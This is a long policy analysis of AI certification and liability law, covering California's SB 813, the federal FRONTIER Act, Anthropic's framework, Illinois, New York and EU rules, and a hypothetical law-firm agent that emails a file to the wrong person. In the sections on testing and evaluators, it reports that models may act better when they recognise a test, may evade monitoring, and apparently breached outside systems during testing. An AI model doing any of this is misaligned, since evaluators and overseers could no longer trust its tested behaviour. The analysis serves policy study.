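The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back in May 2025. McNerney rewrote it in January 2026 and removed the liability protection, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). A new state commission would designate IVOs, which would still certify AI systems. Fathom continued to support the bill, comparing IVOs to the bodies behind private accounting standards and green-building certificates. TechNet now objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". That was a fair criticism, although the liability protection that served as the incentive in the first version had been the main reason consumer groups opposed it.

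In June, McNerney divided the standards into two levels. A minimum standard would show that a system met the requirements of state law, and an advanced standard, in which IVOs would specialise, would show that it substantially exceeded them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records a further change for a hearing on 1 July. Under that change, an audit that followed one of the state's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

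The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the commission and its standards would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. On 24 August, legislators removed the commission and the two levels of standards, and gave the state's Government Operations Agency a smaller set of tasks. The Assembly passed the bill on 30 August by 67 votes to 6, and Newsom signed it on 9 September.

| Version | Effect in a lawsuit | Who could use it | The pedestrian's family |
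|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defence, except to claims of intentional misconduct | Any defendant | Could not recover from the fleet operator or the developer |
| May 2025 | The court presumes reasonable care until it sees contrary evidence | The developer of a certified system | Could sue the operator as usual, and the developer with some evidence of carelessness |
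| January 2026 | None stated | Nobody | Could sue both under ordinary law |
| July 2026 and the final law | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Either side | Can sue both, and the jury may hear about the audit |

### What the final law does

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops both the defence and the presumption, leaving no liability shield. It also no longer provides for certifying AI systems. Instead, the Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, and California will leave the assessment of systems to them. An IVO could publish a useful list of a system's weaknesses without deciding whether the system passes.

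The law states that it is not a "recommendation or endorsement by the state of any AI system or model", and the agency must put a similar statement on its website. A hospital that used an assessed tool could truthfully tell a jury only that an organisation the state considered competent had examined the tool, not that California had approved it.

The clause about lawsuits covers the "development, modification, or use" of AI, so it applies to deployers as well as developers. It can help either side in a lawsuit. Suppose a hospital uses an audited tool to decide which emergency patients to see first. The auditors warned in their report that the tool often underrates chest pain in women, and a woman has a heart attack after waiting five hours. The hospital can cite the audit to show that it chose the tool carefully, but her lawyer can use the same report to ask why nobody acted on the warning.

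The clause mostly restates the ordinary American rule that compliance is only evidence, which is roughly what Consumer Attorneys of California had argued for in 2025. It may still make a practical difference, because the law declares an audit relevant. A judge would therefore find it harder to keep the audit from the jury, as the Pennsylvania judge kept out the safety standards for Michael Sullivan's scaffold.

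But the wording is open to dispute. The clause refers to an audit that someone "has performed", without requiring that the system passed it or that an IVO carried it out. The audit must follow a standard "identified under this chapter". Earlier versions required the commission to write and publish standards, but the final law only requires the agency to consider existing ones and hold working groups to help identify them, so lawyers may disagree about which standards count.

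The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised this problem in its letter against the bill, according to CalMatters. It also warned that voluntary audits could become expected in practice. The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO, and failure to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. But an injured person's lawyer could tell the jury that a careful company would have had its system audited. The trade group is probably right that some lawyers will try this. That isn't obviously bad, because companies that fear the argument would have a reason to volunteer for audits, and injured people would keep all their rights.

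### Who pays the assessors, and when they can start

An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result, so a developer can't offer a bonus for a good report. The developer can still hire a more lenient IVO the next year, and Europe's system of notified bodies has the same weakness. The agency can set rules on conflicts of interest, and it must develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO whose conduct casts doubt on its objectivity. Developers should also be less tempted to look for a lenient IVO than they would have been under the 2025 versions, because a lenient report no longer brings immunity and a jury can disregard it.

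The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements and the criteria for choosing IVOs. It can't sensibly designate any IVOs until it has published them, and an IVO's first annual report isn't due until at least a year after its designation, so the public may have to wait until 2029 to read one. According to CIO Dive, the companion Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

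It is uncertain how many developers will use a system that offers so little legal benefit. In 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough incentive. The experiments on trust labels give this only mixed support. But hospitals and banks are more demanding buyers than the people in those experiments, and they could require an IVO's report before signing a contract. Federal proposals to make such audits compulsory would remove the need for an incentive, at least for the largest developers.

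Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the final bill for a more modest reason. It wanted the state to help build up a group of independent evaluators who could "check the homework" of AI companies. That aim is reasonable even if few developers volunteer at first. One of the better objections to the 2025 bill was that it would have made a complete legal defence depend on a profession that barely existed.

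### Ohio, Virginia and Connecticut

Other states have taken up parts of the idea. In its letter to the Assembly committee, TechNet listed Ohio's House Bill 628, which proposed IVOs, and a pilot programme in Connecticut's Senate Bill 5. TechNet feared that companies would face a different definition of good practice in each state. Virginia decided to study IVOs first, with a report due in November 2026.

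Virginia's study doesn't change anyone's liability until the legislature acts on it. Ohio's bill was still a proposal when TechNet wrote in mid-2026, so it gave neither developers nor deployers a defence. A pilot like Connecticut's can show whether independent assessors find faults that developers missed, but participating companies remain liable under the ordinary rules unless the statute expressly changes them.

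Since 2018, Ohio has given companies an affirmative defence to tort claims that their poor security caused a data breach, if their cybersecurity programme follows a recognised framework. No outside certificate is needed. This precedent may make a shield for AI seem more natural in Ohio than it did in California, but a faulty medical tool can kill people, whereas a data breach mostly causes financial loss and trouble.

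If Ohio adopted the wording that California dropped, a hospital chain could defeat a patient's negligence claim in Cleveland by showing that an approved body had certified its AI tool. A patient in San Diego with the same injury from the same tool could still ask a jury whether the hospital should have noticed the tool's mistakes.

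## Certifying frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A hospital, a bank and a law firm may all use the same one, so a single certificate could in theory protect thousands of deployers. By December 2026, Illinois, New York and the European Union had passed laws on how developers must guard against catastrophes involving such models, and Congress was considering several bills. None of these laws or bills would protect a deployer, and the new immunity in the most detailed federal bill is for the certifier.

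### Amodei's comparison with aircraft

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the US government to block dangerous AI models the way it grounds unsafe aircraft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026). He wanted mandatory outside audits.

Anthropic's proposed policy framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would then read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review. The framework offers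 several options for letting a government agency stop a release, some of which would require the agency to go to court.

Anthropic says compliance should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* uses almost the same words. Supporters of California's original plan thought developers needed legal protection as a reward for volunteering, but developers don't need a reward if testing is compulsory.

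OpenAI published its proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal for explaining how federal law would displace state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure the risks.

### The FRONTIER Act and its immune certifiers

Also in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers to hire a federally licensed IVO every six months to judge whether they were managing catastrophic risks adequately, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety advocate who thought the draft was too weak to justify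 displacing state laws.

The draft would have overridden state rules on developing models, but American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that states would have kept their product liability law. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) says that most deployers fell outside the draft's direct scope, so they would have gained no new duties or protection. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far but opposed passing it as written. He objected to its broad preemption and worried that a developer might satisfy the law by hiring an auditor and then ignoring the auditor's advice.

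In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold. The government could raise the bill's threshold but not lower it, although Anthropic expects developers may need less computation to train dangerous models in the future.

At least every six months, a licensed IVO would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. These developers are companies that, over three years, have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

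The bill leaves general state law in place and lets states regulate deployers and users, so people could still sue a careless developer or deployer. But only people seriously injured in a catastrophe, or representatives of the injured or dead, could sue a licensed IVO that had assessed the model involved, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A power company whose equipment was wrecked in a $2 billion cyberattack could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) doesn't mention this immunity.

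The argument for protecting IVOs from lawsuits is reasonable, because a single suit over a disaster could bankrupt any of them, and few organisations would then want the job. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had passed proved inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. But full immunity goes too far, because the PIP case showed why a certifier that answers only to its paying client may be lenient. A cap on damages would leave IVOs some financial reason to be careful.

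LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before House committees. Unless it passes, it will lapse in January 2027.

### A duty of care in the Senate, and the October proposals

In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reported in September that senators were negotiating a separate plan to give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, which would require them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the plan, the government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court.

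The negotiators had not settled who would do the testing. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants federal agencies and the national laboratories to lead it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). A duty of care could help injured people if they could sue over a breach, but it is unclear whether they could, because nobody had published the bill's text when Stan (2026) wrote *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

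Later that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

The October proposals were more concerned with liability. On 7 October, Trahan proposed her CLAIM Act, which would make it easier to sue developers. Cantwell released a separate framework for catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill to make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). That bill could only worsen a deployer's position.

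After winning both houses of Congress in November, Democrats began preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### What Illinois, New York and the EU require

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large developers to hire an outside auditor. Bullock thinks its audit rules are well designed but too vague to work alone, because they mostly require competent auditors who follow generally accepted standards, and no state agency has explicit power to add detail. New York's RAISE Act relies more on developers' own published safety frameworks and risk assessments. Both states require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither gives developers or deployers a legal defence in return for compliance.

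According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), OpenAI supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Developers would have qualified if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

Compliance with the state laws is also fairly weak evidence of care. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A developer that complies has therefore mostly shown that it does what its competitors do, and some compliant developers do less. Bullock points out that xAI meets California's transparency law with a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory terms.

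The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers who sign the official, voluntary code of practice are usually also expected to bring in outside evaluators. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. Passing these tests is not a defence to a claim for damages. Developers must also document their models' capabilities and limits for the companies that build on them. This documentation may help a deployer more than a certificate would.

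| Law or proposal | Who does the testing | Developer's liability | Deployer's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Great American AI Act draft | A licensed IVO | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed IVO, for the largest developers | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Senate negotiations | Undecided | Possibly greater | No reported change |
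| CLAIM Act | Not a testing proposal | Easier to enforce | No reported change |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Not a testing proposal | Greater for hacking | Greater for hacking |
| Illinois | An auditor the developer hires | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| New York | Mainly the developer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| EU | The developer, often with outside evaluators, and sometimes the Commission | Unchanged | Unchanged |

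### Passing a bioweapons test doesn't make a good doctor

Most of these tests check whether a model could cause a disaster or help someone else cause one. An evaluator might test whether the model gives a novice useful help with a dangerous virus, breaks into a well-defended network, or evades its developer's monitoring.

A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is reassuring. A model that knows very little biology would pass easily but give terrible medical advice. A knowledgeable model might also pass, because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Passing therefore does not show whether a model can choose the right antibiotic or find the right legal precedent.

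The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded someone's control. Suppose a medical chatbot contributes to one death a day by recommending a fatal dose. After a year, 365 people have died, but no incident killed more than one person, and bad medical advice isn't among the kinds of conduct the definition covers. An IVO could still truthfully report that the developer was managing catastrophic risk well.

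A hospital's lawyer could still tell a jury that a federally licensed body had assessed the developer's safety measures, and jurors might well infer that the medical advice was reliable. Under Geistfeld's principle, that assessment should barely help the hospital's defense, because the assessor decided nothing about doses.

### The tested model and the model in use

Even ordinary reliability would be hard to test across the ways deployers use a frontier model. The FAA certifies a complete aircraft, whereas a frontier model is more like an engine that each customer builds into a different aircraft.

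If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, emails 1,000 documents in a test without a mistake, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3 in 1,000. A law firm that sends 200 documents a day could still misdirect three a week. The estimate also assumes that the firm's documents and contacts resemble those in the test, so a hospital using the same model for discharge letters would need a different test.

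The model may also change after the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. It recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower rule, under which an IVO would have to report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, but only if the change concerned catastrophic risk. An update that made a model worse at addressing emails would not require a report.

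Deployers create other risks themselves. Connecting a text-only model to an email account, for example, makes it possible for the model to send a file to the wrong person. A firm that tells its agent to finish tasks without asking questions also removes a safeguard that the evaluator may have seen working.

Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Models sometimes write, while working on a task, that it might be a test. This makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that a model behaves worse elsewhere. PIP hid its unapproved silicone whenever it knew that auditors were coming. A model could likewise behave better in tests than in ordinary use, even if nobody at the company intended it, so evaluators also need evidence from ordinary use.

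### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose labelling each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence its findings deserve.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. This is the highest level anyone achieves today, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors have more access to confidential information, depend less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

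Auditors at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take even less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, so no audit available today can rule out that the developer misled the auditor. Boeing's employees misled the FAA and PIP misled TÜV, so this risk is not remote.

The levels would be useful in court because an expert who cited "AAL-1" would tell the jury how much confidence the audit supports. A jury that heard only "audited" would not know this. But the levels don't measure whether an audit is relevant to a particular use, so a law firm would learn nothing about using a model on its emails from an AAL-4 finding about biological weapons.

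Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover more than the federal bills would, including unintended errors that harm a user. They support safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, as long as these protections don't leave a gap in liability, but they don't propose a safe harbour for deployers.

### Evaluators need the developer's records and money

Developers usually share confidential information with evaluators only under one-off contracts, whose terms are rarely public. Brundage and colleagues note that under these contracts developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

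The dependence matters most when something goes wrong. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026, AI companies disclosed new incidents in which their agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing.

An outside evaluator that wants to know how such a breach happened needs records that the developer holds. If the developer leaves some out, the evaluator may not know. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, and certification shouldn't depend on every evaluator being willing to risk that relationship.

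The FRONTIER Act would help by giving IVOs a legal right to see unredacted records and interview staff. Their reports would have to describe any material limits on what they saw.

Under Illinois law the developer pays its auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing developers the least trouble. He thinks the chance of being sued later is the main thing that would deter developers from hiring a rubber-stamp auditor. A certificate that protected developers from lawsuits would remove that deterrent.

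Among other options, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, perhaps with money from an industry fund. Random assignment seems the most promising, because a developer that doesn't choose its evaluator can't reward leniency with repeat business. The EU lets makers choose their notified bodies, and California will let developers choose their IVOs.

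### A confidential file goes to the wrong Anna

Suppose a law firm uses an agent built on a frontier model to find and email documents. A licensed IVO assessed the model's developer in March and found no serious problems. In May the developer updates the model. In June a lawyer asks the agent to send a client's settlement strategy to her colleague Anna Marsh, but it sends the file to Anna Marsden, who represents the other side. The client has to settle on worse terms and loses $2 million.

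The IVO's report covered how the developer was managing catastrophic risk in March. The client's loss of $2 million is far below the bill's $1 billion threshold, and it isn't property damage. The IVO did not examine the firm's agent, the agent's access to email or the May update, so even a perfect review would not have kept the file from going to Marsden.

Many developers let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a while, so the firm could have tested the update on 300 dummy emails before switching. If the update made the agent misdirect one email in 50, the test would almost certainly have exposed the problem. If it misdirected only one in 10,000, the test had about a 3% chance of catching even one mistake.

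The firm could also have limited what the agent could do, even without knowing how often the agent made mistakes. Say the firm sends 50,000 documents a year, the agent misdirects one in 10,000, and the average mistake costs a client $40,000. The expected harm is then $200,000 a year, from five mistakes.

| Precaution | Annual cost | Share of mistakes it stops | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
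| A person confirms every recipient | $100,000 | 80% | $160,000 |
| Software blocks addresses not approved for that case | $20,000 | 90% | $180,000 |

Both precautions are worth the money, but the software block is cheaper and doesn't depend on anyone staying alert through thousands of correct emails. The firm is also the right party to set it up because it, unlike the developer, knows who represents each side. If the update had made the model misread addresses for every customer, the developer could have fixed that more cheaply than the firm.

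### What the contract says

Business contracts for AI services commonly disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, make the customer responsible for checking it, and cap the developer's liability at the fees paid over the previous year. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability for frontier developers, says these developers use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies.

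If the firm had paid $60,000 in the past year, it could recover at most $60,000 of the $2 million under a contract like this. The certificate would probably not affect the cap, unless the contract promised that the model would stay certified or that the developer would announce updates. A large firm might negotiate such promises, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms.

The client never signed that contract, so the cap doesn't bind it. But the client would struggle to sue the developer, because American negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses between strangers. It has a much better claim against the firm, because lawyers owe clients a duty of care. Professional rules also require reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure, and letting an agent email confidential files to any address doesn't seem to meet that standard.

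### Should the law protect the firm?

The best argument for protecting the firm is that it had little control over the model. It couldn't inspect the model or change the contract, and it might not have known about the update. The agent may also be safer than the people it replaced. If staff used to misdirect one document in 5,000, the agent halved the number of mistakes, but a jury would hear only about the file that reached Marsden. Small firms that fear such a trial might keep using the less reliable manual method, and their clients would be worse off.

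The best reply is that a careful firm doesn't need a shield. If it tested the update, restricted the addresses and had bad luck anyway, it has a good defence under ordinary negligence law. A shield would matter most to a firm that took none of these precautions, and the IVO's report doesn't cover whether they were necessary. The client would then bear the $2 million loss, even though it chose its lawyers and not their software. Even the defence that California dropped would not have protected the firm from this claim, because it covered only claims for injury and property damage.

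The reply is stronger, though the firm's complaint about the developer is fair. The law could address that complaint by denying a developer its liability cap when it changed a model without notice and the change caused the harm. The client could then recover from the firm, and the firm from the developer. To prove that the update caused the harm, the firm could give the old and new versions the same request many times and compare how often each chose the wrong Anna. It could do this only if the developer still made the old version available.
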